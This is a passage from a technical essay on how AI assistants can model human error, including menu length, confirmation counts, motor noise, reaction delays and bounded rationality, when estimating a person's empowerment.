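If the assistant assumes $\beta = 3$ and Rosa's is really 1, she faces 19 dishes and usually ends up with the wrong one. The assistant credits her with 2.40 bits, but she has about −1.6. A single guaranteed dish would score zero, so by this measure she would be better off with no choice at all. If the assistant assumes $\beta = 1$ and hers is really 3, she almost always gets what she orders, but the assistant has removed 17 dishes that she would have had about even odds of getting if she ordered them. It credits her with 0.10 bits when she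 has 0.86, and it withholds most of what she could have had.

The two mistakes cost Rosa similar amounts, 1.71 bits and 1.54. This follows from the choice of $\zeta$. When $\zeta = 2$, a menu $r$ times the best length costs

$$\log_2 \frac{(1+r)^2}{4r}$$

bits, and replacing $r$ with $1/r$ leaves the cost unchanged. (The small difference above comes from rounding to whole dishes.) For other values of $\zeta$ the symmetry fails. Once a menu is far too long, each further doubling costs about $\zeta - 1$ bits, while each halving of a menu that is far too short costs about 1 bit. Overrating is therefore the worse mistake in extreme cases if $\zeta$ is above 2, and underrating is worse if it is below.

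So the right menu depends on a value judgment as well as on Rosa. With $\zeta = 1.1$, even a person whose $\beta$ is 1 should get 17 dishes. Heitzig and Potham's main argument for $\zeta = 2$ is symmetry. Certain control over $k$ outcomes scores $\log_2 k$, so they want $k$ equally likely outcomes that the person can't influence to score exactly $-\log_2 k$. This symmetry is tidy, but it is little evidence of how people would trade variety against mistakes.

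The numbers also depend on the assumption that each new dish distracts Rosa as much as the last. Nineteen dishes sorted under headings are easier to choose from than nineteen in an unsorted list, and $\beta$ would have to change with the layout to reflect this.

### How many times to ask

Now Rosa wants the assistant to buy a non-refundable train ticket, either to her sister's town or to her brother's. Each time she gives a command, she names the wrong town with probability $\varepsilon$. The assistant decides in advance how many matching commands it needs, including the first. If they all match, it buys the ticket; otherwise, she starts again.

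Let $k$ be the number of commands. They are all correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ and all wrong with probability $\varepsilon^k$. With the remaining probability, $q_k = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k - \varepsilon^k$, the round fails and another begins. Adding up the chances of success after zero failed rounds, one failed round and so on gives a geometric series:

$$C = \gamma^k (1-\varepsilon)^k \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \big(\gamma^k q_k\big)^n = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k q_k}.$$

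The discount $\gamma$ slightly lowers the value of getting the right ticket with each command used. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted chance of getting the right ticket is as follows.

| Error rate | One command | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **0.990** | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| 10% | 0.891 | **0.964** | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | **0.856** | 0.830 |
| 50% | **0.495** | 0.480 | 0.445 | 0.376 |

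As her error rate rises, the best number of commands for the assistant to hear before buying the ticket goes from one to three and then falls again. At a 50% error rate, her commands carry no information about which town she wants, so repeating them only wastes time. An assistant that doesn't account for human mistakes would buy the ticket after the first command, whatever the error rate.

Overrating is much worse than underrating in this case. If the assistant assumes that Rosa never slips but she slips 30% of the time, her power is −0.06 bits instead of 0.55. If it assumes that she slips 30% of the time but she never does, her power is 0.91 bits instead of 0.97. The first mistake loses her about ten times as much power as the second, because two unnecessary confirmations take little time and leave both towns available. The balance changes when delay matters more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a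 single command is best even for someone who errs 30% of the time.

The calculation treats each slip as independent of the last. If Rosa has confused the names of the two towns, she will confirm the wrong one every time the assistant asks, so asking only delays her. The assistant therefore needs to know both her error rate and whether her errors come from slips of the finger or from mistaken beliefs.

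### Strong programs with weaker partners

Those results come from formulas, but experiments have also studied the problem by pairing a strong program with a weaker partner and measuring how the team does. Chess players run into this problem when they copy an engine's move and then can't find a way to follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) teamed a strong chess program with a weak one. The strong one was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The weak one was Maia, which learned to imitate human players of a chosen rating from tens of millions of their games. In most of the tests, Maia imitated players rated 1100, who are stronger than only about a fifth of players on the chess site Lichess.

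In one format, a coin toss before each move decides which teammate plays it, and the two can't consult. In the other, the strong player names a type of piece and Maia chooses the move. Hamade and colleagues built several strong partners that take Maia's play into account. One of them simulates the possible coin tosses for the next two moves and picks the move with the best average prospects across them. Its team took 66.5% of the points against a team of Leela and Maia, though the same program took only 14% from Leela in ordinary chess. Another partner, which searches ahead using only Maia's judgment, took about 60% in the piece-naming format and 0.5% in ordinary chess.

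Weakness alone did not make a program a good partner. When Maia also took the strong player's role, its team scored 40% in the piece-naming format.

In the team that looked two moves ahead, the strong player gave up 0.21 percentage points more winning chance per move than Leela did, but its Maia gave up 0.84 points less than Leela's Maia. Part of that second gap came from positions its Maia could handle, and part came from traps the program set for the opposing Maia. In the piece-naming format, the best-scoring partner made its own Maia's moves slightly worse and gained by causing its opponents to make mistakes. An assistant has no opposing team to trick, so the win rates exaggerate what it would gain from allowing for a weaker partner.

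Hamade and colleagues also paired programs with a version of Maia they weren't designed for. Programs designed for a 1900-rated Maia still beat Leela when paired with the 1100 version, but programs designed for the 1100 version didn't always beat it when paired with the 1900 version. In this setting, moderate overrating was safer than underrating. They suggest that programs built for the weaker Maia take risks to set traps that a stronger Maia doesn't fall for. This explanation again has more to do with beating opponents than with helping a partner.

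A rough estimate of the partner's level still helped. Hamade and colleagues took 23 programs, each trained to imitate one Lichess player, and paired them with a strong player whose only model of them was the generic Maia of the nearest rating. The median score was 53.3%, and 18 of the 23 teams did significantly better than Leela's. But level alone was not enough. When they weakened Stockfish, another chess engine, to Maia's strength, it made different kinds of moves, and strong partners trained with one of the two lost when paired with the other. A single skill number such as $\beta$ would not distinguish the two. All of these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human players to later work.

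### Partners trained with copies of themselves

Chess engines usually learn by playing against themselves, which amounts to assuming that the other player is as good as they are. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why this assumption is safe against an opponent but dangerous with a teammate. In their example, the AI chooses a branch of a small game tree, and then the human chooses the outcome. When they are opponents, the AI expects 3 points and gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. When they share the points, the AI chooses a branch where it expects 8, but a mistake by the human leaves them both with 1, the worst result in the game.

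Carroll and colleagues tested this in five layouts of Overcooked, a game in which players cook together in a shared kitchen. They recorded about 16 human games per layout, then used half to build a model of human play and the other half to build a separate test partner. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others trained with the human model. The self-trained agents did very well with each other but much worse with the test partner, and the agents trained with the human model did better with it. The pattern was similar but weaker when the agents played with real people, with significant differences in only some layouts.

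In one example, a person stands beside the plates and a finished soup, and the AI stands by a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to turn round and fetch the onion while the AI serves the soup. An AI that expects the person to follow this plan heads for a plate, although the person is obviously about to pick one up.

Overrating explains only part of such failures. A copy shares the agent's habits as well as its skill, so the agent might also have trouble with an equally skilled stranger who went round the counter the other way. Modeling a person badly can also be worse than not modeling them. Carroll and colleagues were able to test a planning program in two layouts, and it did better in both when it had the correct model of its partner. When it used an imitation model that differed from the partner, the two players could get stuck, and the program could then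 do much worse than a planner that expected its partner to play optimally.

Later work found the same weakness in the trained agents. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that even agents trained with human data stall in the simplest kitchen when a person leaves plates on several counters. Some stand in a corner, and others keep picking up and putting down the same onion. The usual remedy has been to train with a wider variety of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used partners that follow deliberately different habits. In one layout, with 25 human users, its best agent scored higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) compared agents trained in other ways, with 40 people in two of the most complex layouts. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve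 Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agents beat earlier methods on average across the five original layouts without training on any of them, and it also reports better coordination with people.

Such agents prepare for many possible partners instead of estimating the abilities of one. That protects them against overrating a partner, but Overcooked is a poor test of underrating because its score counts soups regardless of who made them. In most of the original layouts, an agent could ignore its partner, cook alone and still do reasonably well, leaving the person with almost no influence on the game. Only one layout prevents this, because neither player can serve a dish without the other's help.

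An assistant trained to play for points can also mistake an unusual choice for an error. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook tomato soup, though it takes more moves than onion soup. An agent whose training partners had all made onion soup ruined the person's plan.

### Whether an assistant needs a model of human irrationality

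Some advocates of empowerment would rather not model human mistakes at all. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of our values, because more power over the future helps with nearly any long-term aim. In a comment exchange where Cannell defended the idea, another forum user objected that people often accept less freedom in return for safety, as when they put fences at the top of stairs, restrict the sale of dangerous drugs and design sockets that don't expose live wires.

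Cannell replied that these are trade-offs within empowerment, since death and disability take away nearly all of a person's options. The objector answered that this works only with a model of human irrationality, because a perfectly rational person wouldn't fall down the stairs and a fence wouldn't help them. The objector asked how to specify that the AI should empower people with human-level rationality rather than ideal decision-makers, and argued that modeling irrationality is an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of aligning AI.

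Cannell thought it unnecessary, and generally a mistake, for an AI to model a person's own beliefs when estimating that person's empowerment. In his example, a child thinks stairs are harmless and doesn't understand what the fence is for. The AI should calculate the child's empowerment from its own, more accurate picture of the world rather than the child's, and it would then put up the fence.

Removing actions can never raise a channel capacity, so if an assistant measures a child's standard empowerment from the top of the stairs, adding a fence can't improve the score, however well the assistant understands falls. The fence becomes worthwhile only if the assistant predicts that the child may fall and counts the empowerment the child would have after a fall.

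Say a child can reach eight places in the house, and a fence would cut off one of them. A fall would leave the child able to reach only two. If $p$ is the chance of a fall without the fence, the child's expected empowerment afterwards is

$$3(1-p) + 1 \cdot p = 3 - 2p$$

bits. With the fence it is $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits. The fence is worth having if $p$ is above about 10%. For a toddler with a 20% chance of falling, it raises the figure from 2.60 to 2.81. For an adult with a chance of one in a thousand, it lowers the figure from almost 3 to 2.81. The assistant's knowledge of what a fall does to a body is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the matter without an estimate of $p$, which is a fact about the person.

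Cannell is right that the assistant should use its own knowledge to work out the consequences of an action. But it also needs to predict which actions the person is likely to take, as the objector says, and that prediction should account for the child's false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham's measure already keeps these two predictions separate. Making them doesn't require a full theory of irrationality. Someone could estimate $p$ by counting falls, without any view on what toddlers want. The objector's worry is harder to answer when the assistant has to predict how a person would act on goals they have never pursued.

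Cannell's argument also assumes that the AI's picture of the world is better where it matters. His post describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which that assumption failed. A simulated assistant had to help another agent reach a reward at the end of a maze tunnel. When it looked far enough ahead, it got out of the way. When it looked only a few steps ahead, the tunnel seemed to offer the other agent few options, so the assistant blocked the entrance.

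Knowing what an action would do is also different from being able to perform it, and Cannell acknowledges this limit in the post. Typing some fairly short string of characters into a computer today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive channel capacity calculation counts that money as already yours because you are free to press any keys, but in practice no one can work out which keys to press. Giving the assistant a more accurate model of the world doesn't fix this error and could make it worse. If an assistant knows the code to a safe and calculates the owner's options from its own knowledge, it will count the contents as available to the owner even if the owner has forgotten the code.

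His remedy is for an AI to model actions as the output of a mind with limited computing power. He expects any powerful AI to need such a model of itself, and suggests that it would at first use that model for others too, until it had enough evidence to tell them apart. An assistant much more capable than the person it serves would then overrate that person, which is the mistake the Overcooked agents made when they trained with copies of themselves.

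## Limited precision and slow reactions

People don't always move exactly as they intend, and they take time to react. Execution noise and delay both weaken the person link, and they are easier to measure than foresight or knowledge. Psychologists have timed people's reactions since the nineteenth century. But each measurement describes a person using a particular device at a particular pace, so an assistant that changes either can't assume the old figures still hold.

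### Eight small buttons or two large ones

*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) splits an interface into a passive part that responds to the user and an assistant that rearranges it based on its beliefs about the user's goals, state and capabilities. Suppose the assistant can arrange a touchscreen as eight small buttons or two large ones, and every button does something different. The user hits the wrong small button with probability $e$, and a miss is equally likely to land on any of the other seven.

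If she is equally likely to want each of the eight outcomes, the outcome has an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing which button she meant leaves some uncertainty about whether she missed and, if so, which of the other seven she hit. The information that her intention carries into the outcome is therefore

$$I(W;S') = 3 - h(e) - e\log_2 7,$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. The buttons are all alike, so no other mix of intentions would do better, and this is the capacity of the layout for her. The two large buttons give $1 - h(e)$, and everyone misses those 2% of the time.

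| User | Error rate on small buttons | Eight small buttons | Two large buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5% | 2.57 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Unsteady | 60% | 0.34 bits | 0.86 bits |

For both users, standard empowerment is 3 bits with the small buttons and 1 bit with the other layout, so an assistant that maximized it would always choose the small buttons.

If the assistant mistakes the unsteady user for a steady one, she gets 0.34 bits instead of 0.86 and presses the wrong button 60% of the time. If it makes the opposite mistake, the steady user gets 0.86 bits instead of 2.57. Underrating the steady user loses over three times as many bits because the large buttons remove six of the eight options. The large buttons become the better layout at an error rate of about 41%, so the assistant doesn't need a precise estimate for either user. It could estimate the unsteady user's error rate at 45%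 and still choose correctly.

Estimating a user's empowerment requires knowing where her misses land. If her finger always landed one button to the right of her target in a row of eight (and on the first button when she aimed for the last), she would miss every time, yet the capacity would still be the full 3 bits. Reassigning the buttons would let her use all of it. Thompson, Loke and Argall (2022), in *Control Interface Remapping for Bias-Aware Assistive Teleoperation*, applied this idea with six people who had upper-limb impairments. They profiled each person's bias in using a control interface and remapped the signals to account for it. This let participants reach more of the device's control space, especially those who had been able to reach the least. Six people is a small sample, and remapping can't remove random scatter.

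Most people's misses are neither constant nor evenly spread. Suppose the small buttons form a ring, and the unsteady user's misses land only on the two neighbors of the button she wants. The capacity rises from 0.34 bits to 1.43, so an assistant that maximized information would give her the small buttons, although she still gets the wrong one 60% of the time. Goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 2$ counts only success, so it is 0.36 bits for the small buttons and 0.94 for the large ones wherever the misses land. The extra information helps her only if software can work out from a miss which button she meant.

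### Size, distance and hurry

An error rate depends on how big the button is, how far away it is and how much of a hurry the person is in. Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, had 16 men tap two metal plates alternately with a stylus, as fast as they could without missing. He varied the plates' width $W$ and the distance $A$ between them. The average time per tap rose almost in a straight line with what he called the index of difficulty:

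$$T = a + b\log_2\frac{2A}{W}.$$

This is Fitts's law. Doubling the distance adds the same amount of time as halving the width. MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, reprints the averages for the lighter of Fitts's two styluses, and a straight line through them has $a \approx 13$ milliseconds and $b \approx 95$ milliseconds per bit. For a button 2 cm wide and 16 cm away, the index is $\log_2(32/2) = 4$ bits, so the movement takes

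$$13 + 95 \times 4 = 393 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

A button 8 cm wide at the same distance takes 203 milliseconds. (The numbers describe college students with a stylus in 1954. The form of the law has held up for many other devices and parts of the body, but $a$ and $b$ have to come from the person and device in question.)

Fitts's participants set their own pace and missed only about 1% of the time. *Perceived Cost and Intrinsic Motor Variability Modulate the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off* points out that the law appears only when the error rate stays constant. An assistant often needs to work in reverse and estimate how many misses to expect when a person has less time than they would like. MacKenzie describes the effective width, which is the width of a target that someone's taps would miss 4% of the time, equal to 4.13 standard deviations of where the taps land. In 300 milliseconds, the formula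 allows about 3 bits, which corresponds to an effective width of 3.9 cm at this distance. The person would then miss the 2 cm button about 29% of the time. This is a rough extrapolation, since MacKenzie notes that the law predicts less well once timing becomes the constraint. Still, if a screen times out too soon, an assistant could underestimate how precisely the user can tap.

Taps scatter more when people hurry, partly because the signals from nerves to muscles are noisy, and the noise grows with the strength of the signal. In motor neurons, the standard deviation of the noise is about 10% to 25% of the average firing rate. Faster movements need stronger signals, so they are less accurate.

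Modeling motor noise as constant, rather than proportional to force, reverses the predicted effect of speed on accuracy. Suppose a force moves a simple mass over a fixed distance in time $T$, with no correction on the way. If the noise is constant, it has less time to build up in a quick movement, and the spread of final positions grows as $T^{3/2}$. If the noise is proportional to the force, the spread shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Allowing twice as long makes the spread 2.8 times as large with constant noise and about 30% smaller with proportional noise. An assistant that used the constant-noise model would conclude that rushing people makes them more accurate.

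*Perceived Cost and Intrinsic Motor Variability Modulate the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off* describes a theory that Fitts's law arises because people slow down to suppress this noise. It also found that children with dystonia, a movement disorder, had a wider spread and fewer hits than other children. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* argues that noise in carrying out a movement is only part of the explanation. Its analysis of motor cortex activity in monkeys suggests that planning also varies, and that this variation depends on target size. If that is true of people, an assistant can't measure someone's scatter on large buttons and assume the same scatter on small ones.

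### How late a person responds

Even someone with a perfectly steady hand acts on slightly old information. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a pattern appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, including about 18 milliseconds of delay from the monitor and mouse. Each person's times varied between trials, with a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds.

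Average reaction times in other large studies range from 233 to 397 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the equipment, which can add up to 100 milliseconds. An assistant that times a user on their own device measures the user's reaction time plus the device's delay. That total is the right figure for that device, but it may change when the user buys a new one.

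Estimating a person's reaction time from their age is a poor substitute for measuring it. Woods and colleagues found that reactions slowed by 0.55 milliseconds per year of age, while *Quantification of reaction time in an Arctic population* found about 6 milliseconds per year among adults in Greenland. Over 40 years, these rates add 22 and 240 milliseconds. Differences between the tests may account for some of this gap, but an assistant that relied on the wrong rate could misjudge an older user's reaction time by about a fifth of a second.

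Tests with one signal and one response give something close to a minimum reaction time. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025), 20 people without paralysis took 165 milliseconds to click a mouse when a target appeared on a blank screen, and 370 milliseconds when the click was to brake for an obstacle in a driving simulator.

Zou and colleagues also tested a man who is paralyzed in all four limbs and controls a computer through electrodes implanted in his brain. He was faster than the comparison group in both tests, at 137 and 290 milliseconds. But in the simple test his specificity, which falls with every false or badly timed click, was 73%, compared with 88% for the group. The group's three fastest people had specificities between 65% and 75%, so some of the speed in this test probably came from guessing. In the braking test,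 his specificity was 98%, not significantly different from the group's. An assistant that recorded only reaction times would overrate people who respond before they are sure.

### Correcting errors along the way

A delay matters most when a person is correcting mistakes as they go. Open-loop estimates leave these corrections out, so they let every error build up until the end. Suppose a movement has $n$ steps, and each adds an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Without feedback, the final position has variance $n\sigma^2$. Now suppose the person sees each error $d$ steps late and cancels it exactly. Only the last $d+1$ errors remain, so the variance is $(d+1)\sigma^2$. If the range of places they can aim for is large compared with the noise, correction is worth about

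$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{d+1}$$

bits.

In a 2-second movement divided into 50-millisecond steps ($n = 40$), a person with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds ($d = 4$) gains 1.5 bits from seeing what they are doing. If the equipment adds another second of delay ($d = 24$), they gain only 0.34 bits. The gain is also 0.34 bits if there is no added delay but the movement lasts only 0.4 seconds, about as long as the tap on the 2 cm button, because the movement is half over before they can respond to anything. An open-loop estimate is therefore nearly right for pressing buttons, but it badly underestimates the empowerment of someone who is steering.

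Du and colleagues define empowerment with open-loop actions, so errors that a real player would have corrected lower the score.

People seem to need less help when they can see what is happening. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), users controlled a mobile robot at home through electrical signals from their muscles. Automatic help with aligning the robot made their task times much more consistent. But when they were close to the task and had continuous camera images, manual control was sometimes just as efficient, because they could correct the alignment themselves.

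Zou and colleagues' paralyzed participant also drove a real car in Michigan from his home state of California, at no more than 4 miles per hour. In a mock town, his steering commands took an average of 1.33 seconds to show up as movement in the video, enough time for the car to travel about 2.4 meters at top speed. The lag was 0.75 seconds on an obstacle course and 0.2 seconds in a driving simulator. Longer lags went with lower driving scores after adjusting for route length ($r = -0.953$), but the three tasks also differed in other ways, such as the simulator having a separate command for braking. Before the adjustment, he scored slightly higher on the obstacle course (0.939 out of 1) than in the simulator (0.924), so the correlation is weak evidence for how much of the difference came from lag.

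When the delay is too long for continuous correction, an assistant can let the person make fewer decisions that each have a larger effect and don't need a split-second response. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) describes such a system for operating a robot on the Moon, where signals arrive seconds late. The robot carries out skills it has learned, and the operator helps position its base and takes over when something goes wrong.

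### When noise depends on the situation

The variance that Du and colleagues use counts noise as control, but a measure that subtracts noise can also go wrong if it subtracts the same amount everywhere. Suppose an assistant can send a wheelchair user to a smooth hall or a gravel yard. The yard is bigger, so she can aim for places farther apart, but the wheels slip on the gravel. If the places she aims for and the slips both follow bell curves, her control is

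$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{spread}^2}{\text{noise}^2}\right)$$

bits, where the spread and the noise are standard deviations.

| | Hall | Yard |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of places she can aim for | 2 m | 3 m |
| Actual noise | 0.5 m | 3 m |
| Her actual control | 2.04 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Estimate with noise of 1 m everywhere | 1.16 bits | 1.66 bits |
| Variance of where she ends up | 4.25 m² | 18 m² |

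An assistant that assumes 1 meter of noise everywhere sends her to the yard, where she has a quarter of the control she would have in the hall. Using the variance leads to the same mistake and makes the yard look even better.

A person's movements are also noisier in some situations than in others. A steep ramp or a deadline calls for stronger or faster movements, which are less accurate. An assistant that measured someone's noise while they were relaxed would overestimate their accuracy in those situations.

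### Commands that an interface registers wrongly

People with severe paralysis can operate a wheelchair or robot with a sip-and-puff device, a straw that recognizes hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. Four commands are too few to control every movement at once, so some breaths move the robot and others switch between modes, such as moving sideways and turning. A puff of the wrong strength can therefore trigger a different command from the one the user intended.

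Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, model the gap between the breath a person intends and the one the device registers. The user wants an action $a$, chooses a breath $\phi_i$ to produce it, and the device registers a breath $\phi_m$. The assistant works backwards:

$$p(a \mid \phi_m) \propto p(a)\sum_{\phi_i} p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\,p(\phi_i \mid a).$$

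The term $p(\phi_i \mid a)$ represents the person's knowledge of which breath produces which action. Gopinath and colleagues measured it by showing people an action and asking them to pick the right breath. The term $p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)$ represents execution noise, including any device error. They measured it by naming a breath and asking people to produce it. The assistant steps in only when it is confident in the action it has inferred and the registered breath doesn't match that action.

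Say a hard puff switches modes and a soft puff moves the robot. A user's hard puffs register as soft 30% of the time, and her soft puffs register correctly 90% of the time. The device registers a soft puff. If the situation gives an 80% chance that she wants to switch modes, the chance that she meant a hard puff is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 57\%,$$

and the assistant should probably leave the command alone. If the situation gives a 95% chance, the result is 86%. The noise model is the same in both cases, so whether the assistant steps in depends on how well it can predict what she wants.

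Ten people tested two versions of the assistant by steering a simulated robot along set paths. One version blocked commands that it judged unintended, and the other replaced them with the command it thought the person meant. Replacing commands worked best, with people finishing sooner, succeeding more often and reporting less mental effort. Blocking commands made people slower than they were without help. Without help, someone who switched modes in the wrong direction could often reach the right mode by switching again. The blocking version reduced errors by allowing only the most efficient switch, but people then had to stop and work out which switch that was. The set paths also gave the assistant unusually good information about what people wanted, so replacing commands would be riskier in everyday use.

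In simulations, both kinds of help were less effective when the user was confused about which breath did what. An assistant that treated this confusion as execution noise would overestimate how much its corrections help.

Gopinath and colleagues also ran a pilot study with a joystick and a set of head-operated switches. When they restricted both to the command scheme of a sip-and-puff device, performance got worse and became similar across all three devices. Much of what looks like a user's imprecision can therefore come from the command scheme. *The Interface Usage Skills Test* (2022) describes a way to measure speed, precision and stability on a person's own interface. In one task, the person follows a path on a screen, so the intended movement is known. The test leaves out wheelchair dynamics so that it measures only the person and the interface.

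In shared control, a person and a program operate a device together. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, also estimated noise from recordings, basing the noise of their simulated user on 798 cursor paths that people had controlled. The noise is correlated over time, so a cursor drifting left will probably keep drifting left for a moment. Such errors build up faster than independent ones if nobody corrects them, but they are easier to correct because what a person saw a fifth of a second ago still helps predict what is happening now.

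However, their system uses a single $\beta$ to represent every departure from the best movement when it infers the user's goal. Suppose a user is reaching for one of two objects that are 30 degrees apart, and a tremor pushes her 20 degrees toward the wrong one. With Farhadi and colleagues' weighting, that single movement gives the wrong object a 77% probability if $\beta = 10$ and 53% if $\beta = 1$. Under their analysis, the system should also assist less when the goal is uncertain, so a low $\beta$ would make it less likely to pull her toward the wrong object but slower to help her reach the right one.

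## Limits on how much information a person can process

A person with steady hands and quick reactions can still order the wrong dish, because comparing options takes mental effort. The Boltzmann rule represents such mistakes with a single number, $\beta$, but does not explain them. Information-theoretic bounded rationality explains them by assuming that people have a default way of acting and depart from it only as far as the result is worth the effort.

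### The price of departing from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the cost of that effort from a few assumptions. The cost of bringing about an event depends only on how likely the event already was, unlikely events cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm fits, so an event of probability $p$ costs $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln p$, where $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between information and utility. For someone who moves from a default policy $p_0$ to a policy $p$, the expected cost is the divergence between the two, and the person maximizes

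$$F(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$p^*(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} p_0(a')\,e^{\beta U(a')}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $U(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p_0(a)} + \ln Z\big]$. Substituting this into $F$ makes the default cancel:

$$F(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln Z - \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}\right].$$

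The remaining sum is the divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $p^*$, the default reweighted by $e^{\beta U}$. If every action is equally likely by default, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. At $\beta = 0$ the person follows the default regardless of $U$, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always picking the best action.

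An old objection to theories of this kind is that weighing the benefits of thinking against the effort it takes is harder than making the original choice, so a person with limited capacity could hardly do it. Ortega and Braun reply that a person doesn't need to do this weighing and can instead look at options at random, remember the best one so far and stop when time runs out. To an observer, the resulting choices look much like the formula's, with $\beta$ corresponding to the number of options the person looks at.

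### Habit and rate-distortion theory

The formula needs a default policy from somewhere. A natural candidate is the person's average behavior across situations, $P(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, where the situation $s$ includes what the person wants. The average divergence is then a mutual information:

$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log_2\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)} = I(S;A).$$

The person trades off utility against the number of bits about the situation that reach their actions. Engineers study this problem in rate-distortion theory, which describes how to minimize the number or severity of errors when a channel carries limited information. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* presents the psychological model as an application of that theory, with lost reward as the error. On the curve of best possible trade-offs, the slope $1/\beta$ is the rate at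 which utility increases with information.

This model can predict that people ignore some of their own wishes. Suppose Rosa wants floor 6 nine times in ten and floor 2 otherwise, values the right floor at 1 and the wrong one at 0, and has $e^\beta = 7$. Pressing 6 every time gets her the right floor 90% of the time without any thought. Getting it right every time would take 0.47 bits of information per trip. At this $\beta$, processing a bit lowers her utility by 0.36, so she would lose 0.17 to gain 0.10. Partial attention isn't worth it either, so she always presses 6, even on evenings when she meant to visit her friend on floor 2. An assistant that watched her would never see her press 2 and might conclude that she has no use for the button. A reminder on the screen would help her more than a new layout, because it makes the information easier to process.

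### A fixed price or a fixed budget

A constant $\beta$ means that each bit of information a person processes carries the same penalty, so they process fewer bits when those bits are less useful. A person might instead process a fixed number of bits for each choice, and $\beta$ would then vary so that they always use that number. The two models can make identical predictions for one set of options, but their predictions differ when the assistant changes the number of options.

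Take eight equally likely options, with a default that favors none of them, and a person who values the one she wants at 1 and the rest at 0. With $e^\beta = 7$ she picks it with probability $7/(7+7)$, or half the time. The information she uses is

$$\log_2 8 - h(0.5) - 0.5\log_2 7 \approx 0.60 \text{ bits},$$

where $h$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event. Now the assistant offers 64 options. If $\beta$ stays fixed, she is right $7/(7+63) = 10\%$ of the time. If the budget stays at 0.60 bits, she is right with the probability $p$ that solves

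$$\log_2 64 - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2 63 = 0.60,$$

which is about 22%. (For the Boltzmann rule to produce that figure, $e^\beta$ would have to rise from 7 to about 18.)

| | Eight options | 64 options |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\beta$: picks the right one | 50% | 10% |
| Fixed $\beta$: information used | 0.60 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Fixed $\beta$: goal-attainment power ($\zeta = 2$) | 1.00 bits | −0.64 bits |
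| Fixed budget: picks the right one | 50% | 22% |
| Fixed budget: information used | 0.60 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Fixed budget: goal-attainment power ($\zeta = 2$) | 1.00 bits | 1.69 bits |

An assistant that assumed a fixed $\beta$ would offer a person six options, by the menu-length rule that follows from Heitzig and Potham's measure, but one that assumed a fixed information budget would keep adding options indefinitely. On a long menu of $k$ options, the person's chance of success falls only about as fast as $1/\log k$, while the number of goals grows as $k$. Her power therefore eventually rises without limit for any value of $\zeta$, as standard empowerment does.

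If the assistant offers 64 options and the person has a fixed $\beta$, she loses 1.67 bits of power compared with a menu of six. If it offers six and she has a fixed budget, she loses 0.73 bits compared with a menu of 64. An assistant that can't tell which model fits should therefore lean toward the shorter of these two menus.

Which model fits probably depends on how the options are laid out. Someone who takes five random looks at a jumbled list, possibly at the same item twice, will find the right item 49% of the time if the list has eight items and 8% of the time if it has 64, which is close to the fixed-$\beta$ prediction. In an alphabetical list, the person can rule out a large share of the remaining items with each look, so a longer list reduces their chance of success much less. The assistant usually controls the layout, so it can partly choose which limit applies.

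### People fall back on what they usually do

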